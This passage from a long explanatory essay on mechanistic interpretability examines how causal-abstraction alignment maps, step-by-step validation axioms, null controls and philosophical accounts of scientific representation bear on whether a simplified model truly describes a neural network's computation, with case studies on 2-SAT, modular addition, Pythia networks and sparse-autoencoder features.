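| Non-linear, 8 layers | nearly perfect throughout, including with random weights |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | perfect only later in training |
| Linear | close to perfect only at the end, roughly following the network's own performance |

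The network began to do the task at around step 3,000. An alignment that is nearly perfect before then can't describe how the network does the task, because the network doesn't do it yet. The map itself must have learned to do the task from the network's activations.

These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Random networks don't, so the high scores on them are an experimental finding without a proof. The experiments are also more worrying for practice than the proof. Researchers would not write out a lookup table with 999,000 entries by hand, but they do train alignment maps, and these maps passed on held-out test examples.

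The dilemma in the title is that if researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network stores in other ways, but if they allow more powerful maps, a high score means less. Researchers have no agreed way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Those who used probes had the same argument years ago, since a powerful enough probe can learn the variable it is supposed to detect. They proposed several remedies, such as testing how well the probe memorises arbitrary labels or measuring the length of its description, but Sutter and colleagues say that they never settled the matter.

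### Linear maps

The most common response is to allow only linear maps, usually rotations. A reasonable argument for this is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations before it, so later layers can easily use information that lies along a direction. A variable that only a complicated function can extract may be of no use to the rest of the network. Earlier work on hierarchical equality supports rotations in particular. In 2024, Geiger and other colleagues found that no grouping of individual neurons in a trained network fitted the three-step algorithm, but rotating a layer's activations was enough to reveal it.

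The evidence that networks store everything linearly is mixed. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols developed "onion" representations, in which the direction of an activation gives the symbol and its size gives the position. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. However, most of the work that could have found one assumed linearity from the start.

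Sutter and colleagues found that accuracy with linear maps followed the largest Pythia network's performance more closely than accuracy with non-linear maps did. This inclined them to believe that the network stored the variable linearly, but they could not justify that formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may learn part of the task by itself.

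Whether an algorithm counts as an abstraction of a network also depends on which linear maps are allowed. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes whether the first pair matches but never uses the result. Another part of the circuit, which takes all four objects as input, produces the final answer. The three-step algorithm is still an abstraction of this circuit under a suitable recoding.

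An adding network can have the same defect. Suppose one layer holds L = x + y and M = x + y + z, and the output copies M. A researcher recodes the layer as L and M − L, using a linear, invertible map. If she replaces L and holds M − L fixed, M changes too. The output becomes the source's x + y plus the base's z, as hypothesis A predicts. A scores 100% although nothing in the network uses L. No rotation gives A that score in this network, because rotated coordinates are at right angles to each other and L and M − L are not.

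Rotations also allow more than one model to fit the same network. Suppose that a layer holds x, y and z along three perpendicular directions and the network adds all three in a single step. The direction halfway between the x and y directions carries x + y, and replacing the activation along it changes the output just as A predicts. The direction halfway between the y and z directions does the same for B. Both models score 100% and correctly predict the effects of their interventions, even though the network never computes x + y or y + z on the way to its answer.

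Limiting the maps to linear ones therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Researchers could use the idea behind 3M++ to set the limit less arbitrarily. They would train several copies of a network from different starting weights, find what kind of map is needed to match one copy with another, and allow nothing more powerful when aligning the network with an algorithm. The limit would then be based on a measurement instead of a general belief about how networks store information, though it would still permit the two rotations just described.

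### New inputs

Another response is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it, because a lookup table has no entries for inputs its author never saw. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, accuracy fell to a low level. They conclude that generalisation should be central to causal abstraction.

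The value of this test depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones. The maps for random networks had passed on held-out sentences whose names could also occur in training, but they failed when the names were new. A map could presumably pass with new names and still fail on a sentence with a different structure, so researchers need to say which variations they tried. For the adding network, they might train the map on numbers up to 6 and test it on 7, 8 and 9.

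Geiger and colleagues give generalisation an even larger role, because they think it explains why people resist some alignments. Their principle of "no computation without abstraction" holds that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it, after some invertible recoding of the system's variables. The recoding need not be linear, so the principle allows the alignments that Sutter and colleagues' theorem guarantees. They are inclined to accept the condition as sufficient too, for someone who wants to explain only one fixed set of behaviour. From the alignment, that person learns how to control the network in terms they understand, and how to change one variable without disturbing the others. The interventionist view ties explanation to answering questions about what would happen if things were different, so on that view a good explanation provides this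 kind of knowledge. Geiger and colleagues suggest reading the theorem as good news, since it shows that such control is always possible in principle.

The random Pythia networks count against this reading, because control over their output seems to depend on both the map and the network. A researcher with the 8-layer map can control a random network's output in terms of the order of the names, but only by sending the activations through a map that has learned the task. A researcher who studied the network without the map would find nothing that responds to the order of the names in the required way.

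Geiger and colleagues also hesitate because some of the interventions may be too complex for anyone to carry out. They say that Sutter and colleagues found the required interventions strikingly hard to identify. That description fits the copying algorithm, whose scores never rose above chance, but is harder to reconcile with the near-perfect scores for the equality algorithms and the language networks.

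Geiger and colleagues' main qualification concerns prediction. Researchers see only a small sample of what a network does, and they usually want to know what it will do next. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces, and we explain this by the three-step algorithm, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too. The explanation is right only if the child's mind treats "both arrows point up" as another case of sameness. For networks, Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which causal variables located with linear maps helped predict how language networks would behave on altered versions of a task. In one such task, the network judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. An alignment that uses variables unrelated to how the network works would be unlikely to predict its behavior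 on the altered version. Geiger and colleagues think this may be the best argument for linear maps, and they expect the right restriction to differ between kinds of system, such as brains and artificial networks.

### What internal states stand for

The choice of map also affects claims about what a network's internal states represent. Geiger and colleagues give three conditions for a state R to represent a property P in a task:

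- R carries information about P.
- The system uses that information to perform the task.
- R can misrepresent P.

In the three-step algorithm, the variable for the second pair meets all three conditions. Its value normally indicates whether the pair matches, the final answer depends on it, and an experimenter can set it to "match" when the objects differ, which makes the answer wrong. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the part of the network aligned with this variable inherits its content.

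This gives researchers a principled way to say what a state represents, but if the map is too permissive, the assignment of content will be too. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that in the circuit that never uses its check of the first pair, the recoded variable still meets all three conditions. That variable has no fixed place in the circuit, and setting it requires fixing one part and changing the function that another part computes. Some philosophers would instead determine what the states represent on independent grounds, then use this to rule out strange alignments. That would avoid the regress only if the account of content did not itself rely on causal roles, and there is no agreed account of that kind for the middle layers of a network.

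### Checking each step

Interchange accuracy compares only final outputs, even when the intervention is deep inside the network. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) criticises this and proposes comparing the intermediate steps as well. The method comes from program analysis, where engineers check a complicated program using a simpler one that approximates it.

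They divide the network and the mechanistic model into the same number of steps. A function α translates the network's activations into the mechanistic model's terms, as in causal abstraction. A second function, γ, translates in the opposite direction, turning a value such as "this clause is x or y" into activations that the network can use. A mechanistic model then has to satisfy four axioms at every step i:

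| Axiom | What the researcher compares |
|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | The network's translated state after step i, and the mechanistic model's state after running from the start to step i |
| 2. Component equivalence | The same network state, and what the mechanistic model's step i produces from the network's translated state just before it |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | The network's normal output, and its output when the mechanistic model carries out all the steps up to i |
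| 4. Component replaceability | The network's normal output, and its output when the mechanistic model carries out only step i |

Each axiom allows an error rate ε, the share of inputs on which the two things it compares may differ. Researchers estimate ε from a test set, and Palumbo and colleagues report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

The first two axioms concern the network's internals, and the last two concern its output. In each pair, the prefix axiom allows errors to accumulate across steps, while the component axiom tests each step separately. If every step has an error rate of 1%, the worst-case bound on the accumulated error reaches 100% after a hundred steps, so low error on each step does not guarantee low error over a long chain of steps.

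### Two case studies

Palumbo and colleagues' main case is a two-layer transformer that they trained on 2-SAT, a standard logic problem. Each input is a formula of ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₃", built from up to five variables. The network predicts whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all the clauses. It was correct on 99.76% of test formulas.

The mechanistic model, derived from attention patterns and the activity of individual neurons, has three steps. The first block of the transformer parses the symbols into a list of clauses. In the second block, each of 34 neurons responds to formulas satisfied by particular assignments, and together the neurons cover all 32 possible assignments. The last step outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

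The first step matched the network on every test formula (ε = 0.0000374) when "x or y" and "y or x" counted as the same clause. When the order also had to match, ε rose to 0.849. Palumbo and colleagues reasonably ignore the order, since it hardly affects the later block. Replacing the first block with the mechanistic model's version changed the network's answer at a rate of 0.0418.

They described the 34 neurons in two ways. The simple description gives each neuron a list of assignments and says that it is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The more complex description uses small decision trees, in which satisfying some assignments can also switch a neuron off. The results point in opposite directions:

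| Error rate (ε) at the 34 neurons | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with the neurons' states | 0.309 | 0.182 |
| Change in the network's answer after replacement | 0.0029 | 0.0128 |

The simple lists are clearly worse at identifying which neurons are active, but they preserve the network's answers better, so a researcher who looked only at outputs would choose them. An error about one neuron often doesn't change the answer, because several neurons can recognise the same satisfiable formula.

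The replacement results also depended on amplifying the neurons' activations. A neuron counted as active above 0.5, but γ set it to 2 when the mechanistic model classified it as active. Without this amplification, the answer changed at a rate of 0.135 for the lists and 0.249 for the decision trees. The mechanistic model therefore leaves out how strongly the neurons respond, which the network relies on. Revealing this omission is a strength of Palumbo and colleagues' method.

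A deliberate fault in the mechanistic model's first step shows why the prefix axioms matter. The fault replaced each clause with a random one 1% of the time, which spoils nearly a tenth of the formulas because each has ten clauses. The component axioms gave the same results for the later steps, but ε for prefix equivalence rose from 0.182 to 0.212 at the neurons and from 0.0128 to 0.0315 at the output. The error was smaller at the output than at the neurons because the final step needs only one active neuron, so errors can disappear from one step to the next as well as accumulate.

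The other case is the Fourier-method network, which adds two numbers modulo 113. Its original investigators said that it represents the two numbers as sines and cosines at five frequencies, combines these into sines and cosines of the sum, and picks the answer that fits best. They offered evidence similar to what axioms 2 and 4 require. Palumbo and colleagues checked all four axioms and found a perfect match on the test set, with ε = 0.000335.

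That result depends on what counts as a match. The intermediate values are continuous, so some rounding is unavoidable. For the second step, Palumbo and colleagues treated two states as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, ε for axioms 1 and 2 was 1, the worst possible result. They acknowledge that the mechanistic model doesn't fully capture the network's behaviour at this step. Defining equality by later effects also turns a test meant to check the network's internals partly back into a test of its output.

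The problem of choosing a map also applies to the axioms. Palumbo and colleagues discuss a network that takes the reciprocals of two positive numbers before comparing them, and a mistaken mechanistic model that compares the numbers directly. Interchange accuracy can't distinguish the mistaken model from the correct one. Axiom 1 can if α must be linear, because no linear function maps 1/x to x for more than two values of x. If α can be any function, it can take the reciprocal itself, and the mistaken model satisfies Axiom 1 too. Palumbo and colleagues say an analyst would prefer the model that leaves less of the computation to α and γ, but their axioms don't measure how much α and γ compute.

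### Matching outputs and matching steps

One way to measure it is by length. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) divides the total description length into two parts: the length of the explanation itself and the length of the corrections someone would need to recover the network's behaviour from it. The paper proposes setting a minimum level of faithfulness and then looking for the shortest explanation that reaches it. If the description has to include the alignment map, a rotation adds little length and a table with 999,000 entries adds a great deal, so the table would count against hypothesis B.

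This is a sensible way to trade accuracy against complexity, but how much of one to give up for the other still depends on the person. Gauderis and colleagues separate the complexity of describing a network's parts and connections, which a computer can measure once someone has chosen a code, from the difficulty of relating those parts to human concepts, which varies with the interpreter's goals and knowledge. They leave efficient measures of faithfulness and complexity to future work. In causal abstraction, researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Gauderis and colleagues would first rewrite the network as simpler parts that do the same thing, then ask what algorithm those parts carry out. This leaves less room to impose an algorithm on the network, though the simpler version might not follow the original network's steps.

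For this reason they distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate states match the network's activations, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. If L carries x + y, hypothesis B is behaviourally faithful to the adding network but not explanatorily faithful.

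Gauderis and colleagues ask for more than matching states. From the explanation of each component, it should be possible to reconstruct what that component does, to within a tolerance ε:

distance(component, component rebuilt from its explanation) ≤ ε.

They say that an explanation that meets this condition for every component must recover the behaviour of the whole. This is true when ε is zero, but with any larger tolerance, small errors can accumulate across components, as Palumbo and colleagues' damaged clauses did, so the researcher has to check the whole as well as the parts. The distance can also cover interventions if she measures it on activations that interventions produce as well as on those that occur naturally.

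Hypothesis B shows that the reverse inference, from a faithful whole to faithful parts, is invalid even when the match is exact. The inference is also unreliable as a rough guide. The simple lists for the 2-SAT neurons reproduced the network's answers better than the decision trees did, but they were wrong about the neurons more often.

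## Surrogative reasoning

People build mechanistic models to learn about a network by reasoning about something simpler. A researcher who trusts hypothesis A can work out on paper what the network will do when she replaces the activation at L. This suggests judging a model by whether the conclusions people draw from it are true of the network. True conclusions are evidence for the model even if nobody can compare it with the network's true organisation. How good that evidence is depends on why such reasoning works, and philosophers disagree about that.

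### Shared structure

Chris Swoyer, from whose 1991 paper the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the term "surrogative reasoning", explained it by shared structure. In his view, a representation and the thing it represents have some structure in common, so someone can reason directly about the representation and carry the conclusion over. In the adding network, the reasoning has three steps:

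1. Translate the question into the model. The network is running on (1, 2, 3), and the researcher is about to replace the activation at L with the one from (4, 5, 7). In the model, the variable for x + y becomes 9.
2. Work out the answer in the model, which is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Translate the answer back. The network will output 12.

If the mapping between model and network preserves every relation used in step 2, the conclusion in step 3 must be true. It need not be a full isomorphism, and Swoyer proposed a different kind of mapping.

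This explains why the reasoning succeeds when it does, but a researcher can rely on the explanation only if she already knows that the structure is shared. Usually, she can see which conclusions come true and wants to use them to learn about the structure.

### Starting from the reasoning

Other philosophers begin with the reasoning and say as little as possible about what underlies it. R. I. G. Hughes described modelling as three activities. In the case of a neural network, a researcher lets hypothesis A stand for the network (denotation), calculates 12 within the model (demonstration), and reads the 12 as a claim about the network (interpretation). Hughes offered this account as a way to get some insight into representation, not as a definition of it.

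The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes him for saying little about interpretation. This omission matters in practice because the same experiment can confirm one interpretation and refute another. For example, a language network outputs a probability for every token, so someone has to decide whether "the answer is 12" means that 12 is the most likely token or only that it is more likely than 13.

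In *An inferential conception of scientific representation*, Suárez (2004) states two necessary conditions for representation. The model must point its users towards the target and allow them to draw inferences about it. He declines to explain either condition further, and in *Deflationary representation, inference, and practice* he defends this choice by comparing it with theories of truth that study how people use the word "true" without looking for a deeper property behind it. The inferences need not be correct, so hypothesis B meets both conditions.

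Gabriele Contessa objected that Suárez's account doesn't explain how users get from the model to their inferences. Suárez can reply that he never meant to explain this. But interpretability researchers need an explanation, because they have to know which inferences a circuit diagram permits before they can test any of them.

Contessa's own account requires an interpretation. The user picks out the relevant objects in the model and the target, and takes each object in the model to denote exactly one in the target, with none left over, then does the same for properties and relations. Elay Shech pointed out that, on a strict reading, this makes some kinds of misrepresentation impossible, because a model can only denote objects and relations that exist. Researchers who identify parts by location avoid this problem for objects but not for relations, since L exists whatever it carries, but x may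 have no influence on L.

### One claim through four steps

Roman Frigg and James Nguyen give the most detailed account, called DEKI (denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation). One of their examples is the Phillips-Newlyn machine, a system of pipes and tanks that economists used to model an economy. The machine becomes a model only when someone interprets the water as money and specifies how much money a litre stands for.

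The same steps apply to Hypothesis A. Suppose a researcher draws five circles labelled x, y, z, S and O, with arrows from x and y to S and from S and z to O. The drawing itself is ink on paper. She interprets each circle as holding a whole number, and each circle with two incoming arrows as holding the sum of the numbers in the circles those arrows come from. Under this interpretation, the diagram is a model of a two-step adder, whether or not any such network exists.

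- **Denotation.** The researcher uses the diagram to stand for one trained network, whose weights are in a particular file. S stands for L, a particular direction at a particular layer.
- **Exemplification.** A model exemplifies a property if it has that property, under the interpretation, and also refers to it. This diagram exemplifies "S is 3 on the input (1, 2, 3)" and "S does not depend on z". It is also black and white, but it does not exemplify that.
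- **Keying-up.** A key converts the model's properties into properties that the network could have. The activation at L is not a whole number, so the key might be "the activation is 2S + 1, give or take 0.2". If S is 3, the activation should lie between 6.8 and 7.2.
- **Imputation.** The researcher claims that the network has these converted properties. On both (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 9), the activation at L will lie between 6.8 and 7.2.

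She can now measure the activation to check whether she is right. With the same key, hypothesis B implies activations near 11 on the first input and near 23 on the second.

The key includes the alignment map from causal abstraction, tolerances, and any corrections for simplifications. If she can choose the key freely, it has the same weakness, so she should decide on it before she sees the activations.

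Jared Millson and Mark Risjord objected that DEKI can't distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones. Hypothesis B supports their objection, because it completes all four steps just as A does. This isn't a flaw in an account of what makes something a representation, since misrepresentations should count as representations. But someone choosing between A and B also needs a way to tell which inferences are justified.

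### Five entitlements

Kareem Khalifa, Millson and Risjord tried to supply it in 2022. On their account, a model represents a target if and only if it has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about the target. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom in using good inferences to explain representation, which reverses the usual order. An inference is justified when scientists have secured five entitlements, which Kieval sets out in his discussion of networks as models of the world. The last column below applies them to mechanistic models.

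| Entitlement | What it requires | What would secure it for a mechanistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | The premise follows from the model | Anyone can run the model, or calculate by hand, and get the same answer |
| Characterisation | Scientists interpret the model's parts in light of what they know about the target | A written assignment of variables to sites, with a fixed key, that respects the order of computation in the network |
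| Relevance | The model, so interpreted, can answer the question, and its simplifications are tolerable for that purpose | A question stated beforehand, and evidence that whatever the model omits has little effect on the answer |
| Measurement | Scientists justify their methods of measurement and set the model's values with them | A scale and tolerance for L fitted on some inputs and checked on others, and a demonstration that the method detects effects known to be present |
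| No defeaters | No fact refutes the conclusion or undercuts the support for it | Serious but unsuccessful searches for counterexamples, rival explanations and backup components |

A defeater can undercut a conclusion without refuting it. If the network outputs 13 where hypothesis A predicts 12, the output refutes the conclusion. But if a later component compensates for ablating L, a small drop in accuracy after the ablation no longer supports the claim that L does little, although the claim might still be true.

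Kieval points out that characterisation and measurement depend on each other. Scientists can't justify a measurement without interpreting the variable, and what they can measure limits how they can interpret it. This is a particular problem in neural networks because researchers often find the direction for a variable by training it to fit their hypothesis. They then need new inputs to check the measurement.

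Derivation alone is easy. Someone could train a large auxiliary network to predict what an adding network does, and read off the predictions. Kieval calls this the bare form of surrogative inference, because the user never reasons about the parts. Such an auxiliary network might be useful, but it would not be a mechanistic model until someone said what its parts stood for.

Khalifa and colleagues want to explain representation without assuming any more basic relation between model and target. Sartori (2026), in *Smugglers of reference*, takes up the objection that such accounts tacitly assume one, and argues that they cannot avoid denotation. This dispute matters little for mechanistic models, because researchers openly use denotation when they say which site a variable stands for, and this causes them no difficulty. The five entitlements are more useful here as conditions for believing a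 model than as conditions for it to be about a network.

### What counts as success

These accounts suggest a standard that doesn't require knowing the network's true structure. A mechanistic model has support when it yields new, risky conclusions about the network and independent interventions confirm them.

A conclusion is new if the researcher did not use the result to build the model or fit its key. It is risky when it would probably be false if the model were wrong. Replacing the activation at L on the input (1, 2, 3) with the one from (4, 5, 6) is not a risky test of hypothesis A against B, because both predict 12. Choosing the pair of inputs at random makes the test much riskier. If A is right, B gives the correct answer on only 6.7% of such pairs, so its chance of passing three random tests is about 3 in 10,000.

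An intervention is independent if the procedure that produced the model did not already guarantee the result. If a researcher trains an alignment map to maximise interchange accuracy and then reports that accuracy on the same examples, the test is not independent. Using new inputs would make it more independent, and using a different kind of intervention would do so to a greater degree.

### An empty model that passes

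A test supports a model only if an empty model would fail it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) measured how often empty or wrong models pass tests that scientists use, starting with physics.

Physicists often look for a few variables that summarise a complicated system. A standard requirement is closure, which means that the summary variables predict their own future without help from the full system. Now consider a reduction that sends every state to zero:

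Q(x) = 0.

The reduction's only variable is 0 now and stays 0, so its future values can be predicted perfectly from its present value, but the reduction contains no information about the system.

The researchers tried the empty description on 129 chaotic systems from a public collection, and it passed the closure test on 124. The five failures came from numerical errors such as division by zero, and a version that avoided them passed on all 129. A serious candidate, which kept each system's slower directions of change, passed on none.

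The remedy was to ask what someone could recover from the reduced description. The researchers chose some observable quantities in advance, reconstructed the full state from the reduced one, and calculated

preservation = 1 − (error in the recovered quantities) / (their natural variation).

A description that keeps everything has a preservation score of 1, and a constant one scores 0 or less. Requiring a score above 0.5 excluded the empty reduction on all 129 systems. The stricter test was also tried on 24 systems built with known correct reductions, to check that it did not exclude everything. Of 72 empty or wrong candidates, 47 passed closure alone, but none passed closure and preservation together. All 24 correct reductions passed both. When a program estimated the reductions itself, 17 of its 24 estimates passed.

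A mechanistic model can be empty in the same way. Suppose a researcher's alignment map sends every activation to 0, and her model has a single variable that is always 0. The model and the translated network then agree after every intervention, so the model passes any test that compares only translated internal states. It fails when she translates its state back into an activation, puts that activation into the network and checks the network's answer. This is a good reason to run replacement tests like those of Palumbo and colleagues alongside comparisons of internal states.

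### Three acceptance rates

The study distinguishes a descriptive test, which checks a candidate's defining property, from a consequence test, which checks something that should follow if the candidate is right. Closure is a descriptive test and preservation is a consequence test. Three rates summarise how they perform:

- The null acceptance rate is the share of empty or wrong candidates that pass the descriptive test.
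- The positive acceptance rate is the share of known good candidates that pass it.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates, leaving out the nulls, that also pass the consequence test.

On the 24 constructed systems, closure had a null acceptance rate of 47/72, or 0.65. A low null acceptance rate is informative only alongside a high positive acceptance rate, because a test that rejects every candidate would have a null acceptance rate of zero. All three rates depend on the candidates the researchers chose to include.

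The pattern recurred in three other kinds of physical reasoning. The first was carrying a conservation law from one system to another. Two of six deliberately broken transfers passed a test of structural agreement, but all six failed when the researchers checked whether the target system conserved the quantity. All six genuine transfers passed. The second was inferring a missing quantity from an imbalance. Small calibration errors looked significant until the researchers compared them with the measurement noise. With that comparison included, they recovered a hidden charge of 1.192, against a true value of 1.200. In the third, five changes to a theory's parameters seemed to make no difference to its predictions. Applying the changes locally showed that one was a real redundancy and the other four were symmetries worth keeping.

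These cases were constructed to have known answers. They show that a consequence test can succeed where a descriptive test cannot, but they don't show how often it would do so in research where the answer is unknown.

### Matching two networks

The study then tested whether a particular linear map carries the activations of one Pythia language network into the corresponding activations of another. A map passed the descriptive test if it predicted the second network's activations well on new text (R² above 0.5) or if the two networks' CKA score was above 0.5. Because CKA does not depend on the map, even a wrong map passes when the networks' CKA score is above 0.5.

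For each of four pairings of layers, the researchers tried five kinds of null, such as a correct map followed by a random rotation, or a map fitted after shuffling which activations went together. Of these 20 nulls, 12 passed, mostly because of CKA: 12 passed using CKA alone, and 2 passed using R².

For the consequence test, they changed an activation in the first network, used the map to translate the change into the second, and compared the effects on the two networks' outputs. They did this 480 times for each pairing. The median correlation between the effects was 0.80 for the genuine maps and about 0 for every kind of null. All four genuine maps passed and all 20 nulls failed. Results were similar for protein networks, where 12 of 15 nulls passed the descriptive test but none passed both tests.

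More data would have solved only part of the problem. When the researchers computed R² on the same examples they had used to fit the map, 80% of the nulls passed with eight examples and 20% with 8,192. No amount of data would fix CKA, because it measures the wrong thing.

### Features and their labels

Rejecting every null does not show that the accepted candidates are right either, as the experiments on sparse autoencoders demonstrate. People often label a feature by what it is associated with. The study used

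enrichment = (how often a token comes next when the feature is active) / (how often it comes next overall)

and accepted a label when enrichment was above 4. All 16 nulls failed, for a null acceptance rate of zero. They were easy nulls, however. None scored above 1.2, whereas some real features scored well over 100.

A label such as "this feature is for the token London" supports a risky conclusion: removing the feature should hurt the prediction of "London" more than the prediction of other tokens. The researchers took the 150 most enriched features from each of four layers in two Pythia networks, subtracted each feature's contribution and calculated

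S = (extra error on the labelled token − extra error elsewhere) / standard error.

They counted the label as supported if S was above 1.96 and the prediction of the labelled token got worse. For comparison, they tested other features from the same layer on the same token. These features had different labels but were active about as often and as strongly.

Of the 600 features, 405 had enough data and a suitable comparison. Ablation supported 45% of these, compared with 0.5% of the controls (95% confidence interval for the difference: 29 to 58 percentage points). Enrichment is therefore evidence about what a feature does, but more than half of the strongly enriched features failed a test they should pass, judging by their labels.

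The test itself may have caused some of the failures. To check, the researchers ablated directions that, according to the network's gradients, should affect the labelled token. The test detected 90% of these directions in the smaller network. In the larger one, ablating them often had the wrong effect, so they could not be used to validate the test there. For the smaller network alone, the figures are 0.40 for the labelled features and 0.000 for the controls, so the conclusion still holds.

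The researchers fixed a plan on 1 September 2026 and got a rate of 0.46 for labelled features and 0.07 for controls. After seeing that result, they changed several parts of the method, including the definition of a label and the kind of ablation, and the rates became 0.45 and 0.005. It is safer to rely on the large gap, which appeared both times, than on the figure of 0.005. The 0.45 also leaves out 191 features whose tokens were too rare in the test text, of which 118 shared the single token "send" from the name Townsend. Counting untestable features as failures gives 0.31.

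### Features that seem to reason

The labels in that study were single tokens, so it was fairly clear what should follow from them. Claims about high-level behaviour are harder to test. Several research groups have looked for "reasoning features", which are more active on text that works through a problem step by step than on ordinary text. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to refute such claims.

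They suspected that features pick up habits of phrasing, such as "Wait" or "Let's", and they gave a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose that an activation on reasoning text is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is a fixed direction for a recurring word and g is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread thinly over many other directions. A sparse autoencoder pays a penalty, set by a number λ, for every feature it uses. The penalty removes small coordinates altogether and only shrinks large ones. With a = b = 1, λ = 0.5 and g spread over 100 directions, their idealised version keeps 75% of the word's coordinate. Their theorem implies that it keeps at most 1.4%, on average, of the squared size of the rest. This is a simplified model of how the autoencoder encodes an activation, and Ma and colleagues use it only to motivate their experiments.

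In their view, a genuine reasoning feature has to

- be more active on reasoning than on other text,
- stay quiet on other text that merely contains the usual phrases, and
- stay active when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style.

Researchers who select features by contrast check only the first of these. Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the largest contrast in each of 22 configurations, which combined six open networks, various layers and two sets of reasoning text. When they inserted a few of the words or phrases that most activate each feature into ordinary text, between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active.

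That range includes small effects and uses each feature's strongest response across several ways of inserting words, which makes a positive result easier to get. Large effects were less common, at 23% to 66% in the 14 configurations that used Gemma 3 and DeepSeek networks. Even so, inserting a few words activated many features that were supposed to detect reasoning.

Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. They gave another language system, Gemini 3 Pro, each feature's most activating examples and asked it to guess what the feature detected. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample, for up to ten rounds:

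- ordinary text that activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning examples, and
- paraphrased reasoning that kept the activation below a twentieth of that maximum.

One of the ordinary texts is a complaint about a noisy coffee machine, written in a chatty problem-solving style. Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, and 236 as confounds with high confidence.

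The finding of zero genuine reasoning features is less conclusive than it looks. The system that gave the verdicts also searched for counterexamples, and over ten rounds such a search will find some for most features. It would help to know how often the procedure accepts genuine reasoning features, but there is no agreed example to test it on. The word-insertion results are the stronger half of the study because they don't depend on Gemini's judgement.

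A small steering experiment by Ma and colleagues adds little evidence. They amplified three top features in one network. Accuracy on a mathematics test was 26.7% without amplification and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. On a science test, it was 37.9% without amplification and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with it. They describe the changes as minimal or slightly harmful, but a fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large. It may have happened only because a strong push along almost any direction disrupts the network.

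Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by contrast, so a network could still represent reasoning across many features. Their results do undermine the inference from "this feature is active during reasoning" to "this feature represents reasoning".

### True conclusions from wrong models

One objection to judging models by their conclusions is that false premises can have true consequences. Hypothesis B predicts every ordinary sum correctly, and it would seem well supported to someone who happened to choose only interchange tests on which it agrees with A. The empty reduction is a worse problem because everything it implies about its own variable is true.

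Requiring risky predictions answers much of this. A correct sum is poor evidence for B because every model of an accurate adding network predicts it. The empty reduction makes no predictions about the system that could turn out false. The researcher should either choose tests on which the rival models disagree or choose at random from all possible tests, and should report failures as well as successes.

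Researchers can also ask which of a model's claims led to its successful conclusion. B correctly implies that replacing the activation at L can change the output. This supports the true claim that L matters, but not the claim that L carries y + z, which B did not need to make the prediction. If researchers assess each claim separately, many wrong models with true conclusions turn out to be partly right.

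Researchers can protect a failed claim by weakening it. If "L carries x + y" fails, they can fall back on "L carries something related to x and y", and then on "L is involved in addition". *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses the term "vacuous repair" for a claim weakened until it is trivially true, and recommends including such claims among the nulls. A repaired claim should have to pass a new test that it could fail.

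None of this removes the objection entirely. A researcher can judge how risky a prediction is only against the alternatives she has thought of. A wrong model that nobody has yet distinguished from the right one will have passed all the same tests, and its success will look just as impressive.

### One kind of question

Another objection is that a model may answer one kind of question well and another badly. The sparse autoencoder experiments give an unusually direct measure of this. As well as removing features, the researchers activated them in places where they were normally silent, and checked whether this helped the network predict the labelled token. The two interventions often gave different verdicts on the same 405 features:

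| | Activation supports the label | Activation does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation supports the label | 162 | 21 |
| Ablation does not | 100 | 122 |

The ablation and activation tests gave different results for 121 features (30%). Of the 183 features that passed ablation, 162 (89%) also passed activation, but those 162 were only 62% of the 262 that passed activation. The activation test had no matched controls, so its higher pass rate may be partly because it was easier to pass.

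The disagreement is unsurprising because ablation shows what a feature contributes where it is already active, whereas activation shows what it can do elsewhere. A feature that has backups might fail the ablation test and pass the activation test.

A researcher can respond by limiting her claim. Khalifa and colleagues tie a model's justified consequences to particular questions, and the relevance entitlement concerns whether the model can answer the question at hand. She can claim that her label predicts the effect of activating a feature on Wikipedia text, and leave open whether it also predicts the effect of ablation or holds for other kinds of text. If she later extends the claim, the extension is a risky conclusion that she can test.

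This reply works less well when people want a model for questions they can't test in advance, such as what a network will do in a situation that has never come up. They need some reason to think that the model's success will carry over, and past successes alone don't provide one. Swoyer's account suggests that the reason would have to be that the model and the network share the structure the reasoning depends on. Every conclusion that depends only on that structure would then be true, including the untested ones. For hypothesis A, correct predictions about measuring L, replacing its activation and blocking its effect on the output would be more useful than a thousand more correct predictions about replacements, because success in three different kinds of test would be much harder to explain if the hypothesis were wrong.

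## Models known to be false in places

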